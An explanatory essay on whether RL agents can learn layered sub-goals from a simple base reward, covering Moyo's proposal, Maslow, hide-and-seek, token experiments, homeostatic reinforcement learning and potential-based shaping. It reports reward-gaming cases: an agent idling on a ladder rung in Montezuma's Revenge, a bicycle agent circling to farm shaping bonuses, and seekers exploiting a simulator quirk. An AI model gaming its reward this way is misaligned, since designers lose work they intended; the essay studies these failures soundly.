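# Learning layered goals from a simple base reward in reinforcement learning

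## Base reward, sub-objectives and three kinds of hierarchy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. The designer chooses the reward, which is hard to do well for a complicated task. One proposal for making this easier is to fix one simple reward, the base reward, and have the agent form further objectives on top of it in layers. Each new objective would be worth pursuing because it serves the layer beneath, and the lowest layer would serve the base reward.

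In *Creating Hierarchical Dispositions of Needs in an Agent*, Tofara Moyo (2024) writes that humans and other animals appear to begin with a simple reward function concerned with the basic drives to avoid pain and seek pleasure. They then build layers of dispositions, each of which serves the layers before it and so ultimately the base reward. He concedes that nobody knows the mechanism, but hopes that artificial agents could do something similar, so that a designer could specify a simple reward and let the algorithm develop the complex goals. He proposes multiplying the base reward by learned signals and tests this method on a pendulum-balancing task. The idea is much more general than this method, and evaluating it requires defining some terms.

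### States, actions and rewards

At each step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The agent usually does not know these probabilities in advance. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. This set-up is called a Markov decision process when the current state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next.

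Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a problem of this kind with only three states. It makes a convenient story about a key and a food store:

- The agent searches for a key. Searching brings a reward of 0, and at each step the agent finds a key with a small probability $\epsilon$.
- With a key in hand, the agent receives a reward of $-1$ for every step it holds on to it.
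- If the agent uses the key, the store opens and the agent receives a large reward $M$. Opening the store uses up the key, so the agent goes back to searching.

In the first two states, the agent can either move or stay. Moving means looking for a key or, once the agent has one, opening the store. Staying means idling or, if the agent has the key, continuing to hold it. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, so a search takes fifteen steps on average.

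The base reward in this example penalises holding a key. But an agent that never picks up a key never eats, so any agent that does well must seek keys. A key is therefore a sub-objective, something the agent pursues because it helps obtain the base reward, directly or through other sub-objectives.

### Return, average reward and value

To say why a costly key is worth having, one needs a measure that looks past the next step. The usual measure is the discounted return, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

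$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that it keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end (provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded) and favours reaching a goal sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so an agent in the key-and-store problem would have no reason to look for keys.

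For tasks that go on indefinitely, researchers often score a policy by its average reward per step instead:

$$r_\pi = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(S_0) + r(S_1) + \dots + r(S_{n-1})\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expectation when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $S_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$. Marklund and colleagues use this measure for their problem. One policy is better than another if its average is higher, and $r_*$ is the highest average any policy reaches.

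The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a given state onwards under its policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_t + \gamma V_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The right-hand form matters most for learning, because it expresses the value of a state through the next reward and the value of the next state. Take an agent that opens the store as soon as it has a key. Its value for holding a key is

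$$V(\text{key}) = -1 + \gamma M + \gamma^2 V(\text{search}).$$

With $M = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first two terms alone come to 18.8. The reward for holding a key is $-1$ and the value of holding one is large, and this gap is the whole reason to go after keys. (In practice the agent works with an estimate of this function, which it improves from experience.)

Under average reward an undiscounted sum can grow without limit, so Marklund and colleagues use a relative value, which adds up how far the rewards run above or below the best long-run average:

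$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathbb{E}\big[(r(S_0) - r_*) + \gamma\,(r(S_1) - r_*) + \gamma^2 (r(S_2) - r_*) + \dots\big]$$

where the agent starts in state $s$ and follows the best policy, and $\gamma$ approaches 1 from below. This too is a forecast of what a state leads to.

Philosophers and AI researchers make the same distinction between terminal goals, which someone wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which someone wants as means to other goals. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. Her choice looks the same either way, but the best way to help her differs. If she enjoys vegetables, she would benefit from more of them, but if she eats them only for her health, a healthier ice cream would suit her better.

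A sub-reward is a learned or designed numerical signal that rewards progress on a sub-objective, such as a bonus for holding a key. A reward hierarchy arranges sub-rewards in layers, with those nearer to the base reward beneath those further from it. If a lamp made keys easier to find, a sub-reward for fetching the lamp would sit one layer above the sub-reward for keys. An agent can pursue a sub-objective without a sub-reward, since an accurate value function already assigns a higher value to holding a key. The usual reason to add a sub-reward is speed, because food is rare and a signal that arrives more often can teach the agent faster.

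### Derivation, priority and time scale

A "hierarchy" of goals can refer to three different relations. In a hierarchy of derivation, the agent pursues one goal for the sake of another. A hierarchy of priority determines which of two goals prevails when they conflict. In a hierarchy of time scale, a longer activity contains shorter ones. Much of the confusion about layered goals comes from treating evidence of one relation as evidence of another.

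Breathing and eating show how much priority and derivation can differ. A choking person stops eating and tries to breathe, so breathing has priority over eating. Breathing is necessary for eating, as it is for any activity, but people don't breathe in order to eat. Both serve staying alive, and breathing comes first because a person dies within minutes without air but can survive for weeks without food.

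The key and the food are a case of derivation, and they also conflict, because opening the store destroys the key. An agent that ranked "have a key" above "get food" because it needs the key first would never open the store. An objective that matters only as a means to another must rank below it, even if it has to be achieved first.

Moyo conflates the two relations. In his introduction, he describes derivation, where each level serves the levels before it. In his abstract, he describes abstractions that "prioritize competing objectives" and an equation that orders the learned signals and the base reward by priority. A system can have either relation without the other. A priority order determines what the agent gives up in a conflict, while derivation requires some link that carries the value of food back to the key.

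The model that Moyo names, the hierarchy of needs, adds to the problem because it ranks needs by priority, not as means to one another. In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, the psychologist Maslow (1943) set out five levels: physiological needs, safety, love, esteem and self-actualization. He ordered them by what he called prepotency. A need usually becomes prominent once the more prepotent ones are fairly well satisfied, and a person who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will most probably crave food above the rest. Maslow does not claim that people seek love in order to eat; he describes the basic needs as apparently "the only ends in themselves". He ranks means separately, by how close they are to the needs they serve. The freedom to speak, for example, is almost an end in itself, because people can hardly satisfy their basic needs without such conditions.

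Maslow says the most common reversal of his order occurs in people who seem to care more about esteem than about love. He attributes this to their belief that strong, respected people are the ones others love. Their goal of esteem is derived from their goal of love, but someone who watched only their behaviour could easily think their priorities had changed. Maslow also warns against treating the order as all-or-none. In his illustration, the average citizen has satisfied 85 per cent of his physiological needs, 70 per cent of his safety needs and 10 per cent of his need for self-actualization at the same time.

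*Hierarchical Needs-driven Agent Learning Systems* (2023) applies the scheme to robots. It describes an "Agent Needs Hierarchy" of five levels, in which each level has the lower ones as preconditions. An agent attends to safety first, then to basic needs, then to capability and then to teaming with other agents. In the formulas, the expected basic needs are a sum of terms $B_i\,\mathbb{P}(B_i \mid X_j, T, N_{s_j})$, where $N_{s_j}$ is the level of safety needs. Conditioning each level on the lower ones gives the lower needs priority. Teaming may well help an agent stay safe in a particular task, but this conditioning alone does not make teaming valuable for that reason.

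In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the levels of a hierarchy usually differ in time scale. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that a person actuates muscles every few milliseconds while also choosing a present, deciding on lunch and planning the next step in a career. A hierarchical agent of this kind picks a course of behaviour that lasts many steps (often an "option", which comes with a rule for when to stop) and then fills in the individual actions. The longer activity need not be the more important one, since someone absorbed in career plans still snatches a hand off a hot stove. Shorter activities don't always serve longer ones either. In the key-and-store problem, the agent searches for fifteen steps on average so that it can open the store, which takes one step.

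The word "higher" also means different things in different literatures. In Maslow's scheme, people normally pursue a higher need after meeting lower ones, whereas in hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher level chooses what the lower level does. The proposal that complex goals can grow out of a simple reward depends on derivation, because priority and time scale may help an agent act well but don't give it a reason to value keys.

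### A sub-reward and a value estimate

A key can become attractive to an agent either because the designer or some learning process attaches a sub-reward to it, or because the agent learns from experience that keys lead to food. The two may produce identical behaviour while the food store works as expected.

They part when the world changes. Suppose someone replaces the lock, so that keys no longer open the store. A common learning rule, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. As Klissarov and colleagues write it, the agent revises that estimate after every step:

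$$Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \text{with } \delta = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s_{t+1},b) - Q(s_t,a_t)$$

Here the reward for step $t$ is written $r_{t+1}$ because it arrives with the next state. The term $\delta$ is the difference between what the agent has just found and what it expected. The variable $b$ ranges over the actions available in the next state, and $\alpha$ sets how far $\delta$ moves the estimate. After the lock changes, each attempt to use a key brings less than the agent estimated, so the estimate falls and the agent soon stops looking for keys. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the new outcome stays constant, each attempt removes a tenth of the remaining error, leaving about 12 per cent of the original error after twenty attempts.

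If the agent also receives a fixed sub-reward of 2 for every step it holds a key, holding one brings a net reward of 1 per step. With $M = 20$, $\epsilon = 1/15$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bonus does no harm while the lock works, because opening the store still brings more reward. After the lock changes, the agent maximizes the new total by finding a key and holding it forever. Learning will not prevent this, because it corrects wrong predictions of reward but does not change the reward itself. The agent's value estimate will settle at 100, which is the correct discounted total for a reward of 1 per step forever.

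However, a value estimate improves only where the agent has experience, so an agent that has given up on keys will not discover that somebody has restored the old lock. An outer learning process can also adjust a sub-reward, and the result then depends on how quickly that process works and what it adjusts the sub-reward towards.

Marklund and colleagues have a precise account of what it means to mix up reward and value. A reward function $\hat r$ conflates the two if, for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1,

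$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

The constants $c$ and $k$ allow for changes of scale and zero point, which don't affect which policies are best. $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 1$, the agent receives the value of each state as if it were reward. Designers cause this when they reward an agent for intermediate steps to speed up learning. It also happens when a program infers a reward function from human choices, since people choose with the future in mind and the program may interpret a choice made for later benefits as one made for immediate reward.

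A real example comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on this and similar games using learned reward functions. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The learned function rewarded reaching the top rung, a state that good outcomes normally follow. The agent stayed on that rung indefinitely instead of completing the level, which would have ended the game.

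### Faithfulness and stability

Any proposal for building a reward hierarchy has to pass two tests. One is faithfulness, which means that the best behaviour under the sub-rewards is also best, or nearly best, under the base reward. Let $\hat r$ be the reward the agent trains on, including all sub-rewards, and let $\hat\pi$ be a policy that maximises it. The hierarchy is faithful if $r_{\hat\pi}$, the average base reward that $\hat\pi$ earns, is close to $r_*$. If several policies maximise $\hat r$, each of them has to meet this condition.

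The test concerns behaviour, so the sub-rewards can be very different from the base reward. For example, doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which policies are preferred. A hierarchy can pass the test without being useful. A sub-reward of zero everywhere passes but teaches the agent nothing, so a proposal also needs evidence that its sub-rewards help.

The other test is stability. A hierarchy is stable if it stays faithful, with its layers in the same order of derivation, as the agent's policy, estimates and surroundings change. Constant sub-rewards don't guarantee this. The bonus of 2 for holding a key went from harmless to ruinous when the lock changed, even though its value stayed the same. A stable hierarchy must therefore revise its sub-rewards when the facts behind them change. These revisions require evidence about the base reward, and an agent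 that spends all its time holding keys produces very little of it.

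## The argument that simple drives can produce complex goals

Moyo makes his case for learned reward hierarchies in a few sentences and doesn't set it out formally. Written as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. The policy that a reinforcement learning agent learns can be no more complex than its reward function.
2. Humans and other animals nevertheless pursue complex goals, which they build on a few simple drives.
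3. An artificial agent that starts from a simple reward therefore needs to learn further rewards on top of it.

The first premise is false as he states it, and his proposal would be in trouble if it were true.

### Does a simple reward limit what an agent can learn?

Moyo writes that the complexity of the reward function "inherently" bounds the complexity of the policy, and that this is why designers put so much work into intricate rewards. He doesn't define complexity, but one natural measure is the length of the shortest description, and the key-and-store problem can test his claim on that measure. Suppose the store has a panel of twenty switches beside the lock, and the key turns only when the switches are in one particular pattern. The reward function stays the same, but the best policy now has to contain the pattern, which takes twenty more bits to write down. Adding more switches can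 make the policy arbitrarily long without lengthening the reward function, because the extra information comes from the environment.

The premise also undercuts Moyo's own method, in which a second agent learns the sub-rewards from the base reward. This agent produces a learned policy like any other. If simple rewards could lead only to simple policies, it could produce only simple sub-rewards, and the layers would add nothing.

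In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) take nearly the opposite view to Moyo's. They hypothesize that one can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximization of reward. A squirrel that seeks only to be less hungry still has to recognize good nuts, handle them among leaves and branches, choose where to bury them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. It needs many abilities to do well even by this simple measure because its surroundings are complicated. Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much. An agent that received $+1$ for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company.

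That hypothesis concerns the abilities an agent would need to maximize reward well. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that agents learning by trial and error will in practice acquire such abilities if their environment is rich enough. They do not guarantee how much experience this takes, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

The main example given for this argument is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained to play Go, chess and shogi. It received a reward of 0 until the end of a game, then $+1$ for a win or $-1$ for a loss. It learned by self-play, against versions of itself, so its opponent improved as it did. Earlier Go researchers had divided the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, with a separate objective for each, and had great difficulty combining them. AlphaZero learned all of them from the win-or-lose reward and discovered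 new openings. In chess, it used the same method and reward but learned about piece mobility and other things that matter in chess, so the difference in what it learned must have come from the rules of the games.

Go's rules are short too, so description length isn't the ideal measure of complexity. "Always play the best move" completely describes a perfect policy, but nobody can carry it out. A strong player is complex because of the knowledge it needs to choose well in the time available, and a simple scoring rule doesn't limit that knowledge.

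In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objects that Silver and colleagues' claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that they repeat it without specific evidence. (A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, separately objects that one number cannot express several objectives.) Roitblat has a point, since Silver and colleagues themselves note that someone could choose a reward to induce any behaviour, so it means little that a squirrel's behaviour is consistent with maximizing some reward. But one can reject Moyo's premise without accepting their whole hypothesis. A single case of a complicated policy learned from a short reward rule is enough to reject it, and Go is such a case.

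### Six strategies from one rule

Hide-and-seek is another case, and one can watch the complexity build up. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received $+1$ if they were all out of sight and $-1$ if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. The only other reward was $-10$ for straying too far from the play area. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

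No part of this reward concerned boxes or ramps, but over hundreds of millions of games (episodes) the agents learned to use both:

| Episodes so far (approximate) | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Early training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
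| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later still | Hiders lock every box before building |

Each strategy gave the other team a new problem. The researchers had expected the hiders' defence against ramps to be the last stage, so the box-riding surprised them. It exploits a quirk of the simulation. Agents can propel themselves even when they are not touching the ground, so a seeker that grips the box beneath it moves the box along with it.

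This learning depended on extensive experience and a varied environment. The default model, with 1.6 million parameters, needed 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours of large-scale training to reach the defence against ramps. When Baker and colleagues cut the batch of data behind each update from 64,000 to 16,000 or below, training never converged. With less randomization in the environment, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes learned only to run away and use boxes as movable shields. The reward rule was the same in these simpler environments, so it cannot explain why the agents learned less.

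It is less clear whether the agents acquired complex goals. Fetching a ramp is a sub-objective for a seeker only if the seeker does it because ramps help it see hiders, and counting how often seekers use ramps doesn't establish that. An experimenter could get better evidence by making ramps useless and seeing whether seekers stop fetching them, or by setting a new task that calls for the same sub-objective.

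Baker and colleagues trained their hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents whose earlier training had rewarded them for reaching rarely visited states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks, which were locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for reaching rare states at keeping count of boxes that had passed out of sight. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch and ended up no better, although hiders had already built shelters in millions of games.

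Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse, and that the gains on other tasks came from useful representations of objects. Sheltering a cylinder isn't the same as sheltering oneself, so the result doesn't prove that hiders lacked the goal of having a shelter. Still, it gives no sign of a separate layer that could be reused on other tasks, which a reward hierarchy should contain. The experiment is weak evidence about goals, though it is strong evidence against Moyo's bound on policies.

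### Tokens and conditioned reinforcement

Animals provide better evidence that one goal can grow out of another. Psychologists call an outcome a primary reinforcer if an animal will work for it without first learning its value, as a hungry animal will for food. A conditioned (or secondary) reinforcer gains its value through association with something else, as money does for humans.

Experimenters study this with tokens, which are useless in themselves but can be exchanged for food. The earliest work used chimpanzees. *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)* describes a later experiment in which five capuchins learned to trade green chips, black plastic tubes and brass hooks. Each kind of token stood for one of three foods that the monkey liked to different degrees. The pairing of tokens and foods varied from monkey to monkey, so a general preference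 for brass hooks, for example, could not explain the results. In training, the experimenter put twelve tokens of one kind in the enclosure, held out a hand and repeated "give me". The monkey received the food if it placed a token in the hand, but nothing if it threw the token.

The value of a token can also depend on where the animal takes it. In *Captive chimpanzee foraging in a social setting*, chimpanzees collected tokens and could exchange each one for a piece of carrot nearby or a grape farther away.

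The learning rule in the previous section shows how a token can come to act as a reward without any sub-reward. Suppose an animal has learned that holding a token is worth 10, and it unexpectedly obtains one in a situation that it valued at 0. The base reward at that moment is 0. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference between what the animal found and what it expected is

$$\delta = 0 + 0.99 \times 10 - 0 = 9.9.$$

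The rule strengthens the action that produced the token as much as a reward of 9.9 would. But the token's value is still an estimate, and it will fall if the experimenter stops accepting tokens.

Animals vary in how well they learn to use tokens to get food. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* reports that only females in the first capuchin study could use different tokens for more and less valuable food, and only to a certain degree. In other experiments, monkeys did not use their tokens to obtain a reward or failed to plan ahead with them. Some chimpanzees and capuchins could represent the combined value of several tokens. These experiments support the idea that animals can derive new goals from a basic reward, but typically over a single step, from token to food. They don't show animals building several layers of goals on pain and pleasure.

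### Tests of Maslow's ordering

Moyo points to Maslow's hierarchy of needs for the larger structure and describes it as extensively studied. However, Wahba and Bridwell's 1976 review of the early research found only partial support for the ordering of the needs.

Tay and Diener (2011), in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, used a much larger dataset, the Gallup World Poll. From 2005 to 2010, it asked 60,865 people in 123 countries about their emotions, their satisfaction with life, and needs that closely resemble Maslow's, such as food, shelter, safety, social support and respect. In cultures all over the world, people who had fulfilled more of these needs tended to be happier. However, the order in which they met the needs made little difference to how much each contributed to life satisfaction and enjoyment. The University of Illinois News Bureau quotes Diener as calling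 Maslow's theory "largely correct", with the important exception that people can report good social relationships and self-actualization even if they haven't completely fulfilled their basic and safety needs.

A survey like this measures how needs correlate with well-being but doesn't make people choose between them, so it tests Maslow's order of priority only indirectly. It is an even weaker test of whether some needs derive from others, a relationship Maslow's order never described. If friendship contributes to happiness even among people who are short of basic necessities, that suggests they value it for its own sake, although a correlation can't prove this.

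### Reward as a return to set points

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a more exact account of an animal's base reward. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and glucose within narrow bounds. Keramati and Gutkin represent the animal's internal state at time $t$ as a list $H_t$ of $N$ such variables. The current level of variable $i$ is $h_{i,t}$ and its ideal level, or set point, is $h_i^*$. The animal's drive is its distance from the set points:

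$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right|^n}$$

The reward is whatever reduction in drive the animal achieves:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The exponents $m$ and $n$ determine how needs interact, and the model fits several known facts about motivation when $n > m > 1$. With $m = 2$ and $n = 4$, an animal that is 3 units short of food and has no other needs has a drive of 9. One unit of food reduces the drive to 4, for a reward of 5. If the animal were only 1 unit short, the same food would bring a reward of 1. If it were 3 units short of food and also 4 units short of water, the food would bring a reward of about 1.9. Hunger thus makes food more rewarding and thirst makes it less so, without anyone specifying a priority order. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate how one need can take priority over another with the example of not playing chess on an empty stomach.

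They also prove that when an animal discounts the future, the policy that maximizes its total reward is the same one that minimizes its total discounted distance from the set points. In discrete steps, this takes only a line of algebra:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})\big) = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D(H_t)$$

The animal cannot change $D(H_0)$, its drive at the start, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping its later drives low. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the total depends only on the starting and final states. An animal could then starve for weeks without reducing its total reward, provided it ate at the end.

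This base reward can produce behaviour that looks contrary to the animal's needs. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, each day for eight days. Their temperature dropped less and less because they learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Warming up before the ethanol takes effect moves the animal away from its set point, much as picking up a key gives the agent a reward of $-1$. It is worthwhile only because ethanol usually follows, and the response weakened after several sessions without ethanol. Simulated agents with Keramati and Gutkin's reward also learned to warm up in response to the cue.

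An older theory that also treated reward as the reduction of drives could not explain why animals come to want money or a light that predicts food, since neither reduces a drive. Keramati and Gutkin propose that ordinary value learning transfers the reward from food to whatever predicts it. More recently, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applied their framework to dopamine responses in salt-deprived animals, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applied it to eating over longer periods.

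The reward signal in this account is a forecast. Food takes time to digest, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and other sensations to estimate how far a meal will reduce the drive. This would explain why thirsty animals in another experiment learned to peck a key for water by mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. The estimate can also be wrong, as with an appetite for saccharin, which has no calories. When Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed reward for palatability, their simulated agents kept eating past the set point and settled above it.

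### How simple are the drives?

The formula for drive is short, but it needs a set point for every variable the body regulates, and Keramati and Gutkin attribute the values of the set points and exponents to evolution. An animal's base reward may therefore be much less simple than Moyo supposes.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI systems that would work like the human brain, goes further and argues that humans have many innate drives, including social ones. His examples are the drives to eat when hungry and to avoid suffocation and pain, but also curiosity and a drive to feel liked or admired. On Moyo's account, a mathematician's longing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, must rest on layers that go down to pleasure and pain. Byrnes guesses that it comes almost directly from curiosity and the drive for admiration, which he counts as part of the base reward.

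Byrnes thinks a quite simple reward could take an artificial agent far beyond human abilities. But he doubts that such an agent would care about people, because he believes that human compassion depends on particular features of the brain's reward function.

Moyo could reply that the desire for admiration is itself derived. Other people provide food and protection, and their approval is a good sign that both will continue. Behaviour alone can't distinguish between these accounts, just as it couldn't for Maslow's esteem-seekers. A useful test would be whether the desire fades when approval no longer brings anything else, as the warming response faded without ethanol. Byrnes has only tentative hypotheses about how the social drives work. For now, humans are a doubtful example of complex goals growing from a simple base, because nobody knows how much of the complexity was there from the start.

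### Does an agent need learned sub-rewards?

Even if animals do derive complex goals from simple drives, artificial agents may not need learned sub-rewards to do the same. A value function is enough to explain both the tokens and the warming response. Silver and colleagues make this argument in response to the concern that a single reward signal might provide too little information to learn from. As an agent learns to predict future reward, its predictions provide "rich secondary signals" from which it can learn further associations. Once the agent has opened the store, it learns to value the state just before that, then the state before that, and so on back to the search for a key. A sub-reward for keys would duplicate these learned values and could become outdated.

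So sub-rewards are not strictly needed, but there are practical reasons to want them. One is that a value function has nothing to pass back until the agent has received some reward. The panel of twenty switches has 1,048,576 patterns, so an agent that tries them at random will take about a million attempts, on average, to open the store once. Long before that, it will have learned that keys bring only a loss of 1 per step and stopped looking for them. If it received a sub-reward whenever it set a switch correctly, it could test the switches one by one and finish in at most forty flips.

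The successes with simple rewards largely avoid this difficulty. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins even if both play badly, so AlphaZero could learn from its first games. The hide-and-seek agents received a reward at every step once the seekers could move. Neither case shows that a simple reward is enough when nearly every attempt fails. Silver and colleagues themselves write that learning over very long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback.

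A learned sub-reward, however, doesn't solve the problem as easily as a designed one. A designer can write a bonus for each correct switch because they already know the pattern, but a learning process that has seen only failures has no way to recognize progress and reward it. It might use a general signal such as novelty instead, but Baker and colleagues found that the results depended on how they measured novelty. When they rewarded agents for reaching rarely visited states, the agents moved the boxes most if the researchers counted visits by box position alone. The agents moved the boxes much less if the count also included rotation and velocity, or everything they observed, so the researchers had to pick out the interesting features by hand.

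Another reason is that real agents plan with limited memory and time, so their estimates of distant rewards are rough. A more immediate sub-reward can guide them where those estimates fail. Silver and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, accepting that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal as long as it serves that goal.

Reuse is probably the best reason to learn sub-rewards, because it explains where the information in them could come from. An agent that had opened many stores might learn that keys usually lead to food, and a sub-reward for keys could then guide it in a new place before it had eaten there. Its value estimates for the old stores would transfer less well, since they depend on the rewards and layout of those stores. Moyo names reuse and transfer as a key advantage of his approach, but he has no results on transfer. The hide-and-seek agents' trouble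 with the cylinder suggests that learned skills don't transfer well by themselves, though it doesn't show that sub-rewards would help.

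## When sub-rewards preserve the base objective and when they corrupt it

A sub-reward for progress can stop an agent from ever finishing its task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

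Klassen reduces the problem to a bicycle on a short track. Each step in either direction gives a reward of −1, except the last step into the goal, which gives 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again earns 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this forever and collect far more than 100. The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 for every step back. Going forward and back then gives −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

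### Rewarding changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the base reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential and any environment transition probabilities. On Klassen's track, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions before the goal produce the bonus of 3 and the charge of 3. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares reward designs on a robot locomotion task, direct shaping (an ordinary bonus) rewards the current level of $\Phi$, while the potential-based form rewards improvement in it.

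The proof is short. Suppose the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. Its discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes as $T$ grows if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's policy doesn't affect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if the starting state is random, every policy's expected return falls by the average potential of the starting states.

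Potential-based shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies and not only the top of it, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly. It therefore more than meets the test of faithfulness. For example, a policy that falls 1 short of the best return with the bonuses also falls 1 short without them.

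The reward that Keramati and Gutkin propose for animals, $D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$, matches the formula with $\Phi = -D$, except that it lacks the factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were included, the discounted sum of rewards would be $D(H_0)$ whatever the animal did, so the reward would give it no reason to eat.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with discounting, every step around a loop can bring a positive bonus. This corrects an explanation people sometimes give of the theorem, that the bonuses around any loop add up to zero. If a state has a potential of $-10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stays there receives $-9.9 + 10 = 0.1$ at every step. If it stays forever, the discounted bonuses add up to 10. Any other policy that starts in the same state also collects 10, so the agent gets no extra bonus by staying.

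Another way to see the result is through the agent's estimates. Klassen subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines the best possible action values and finds that

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

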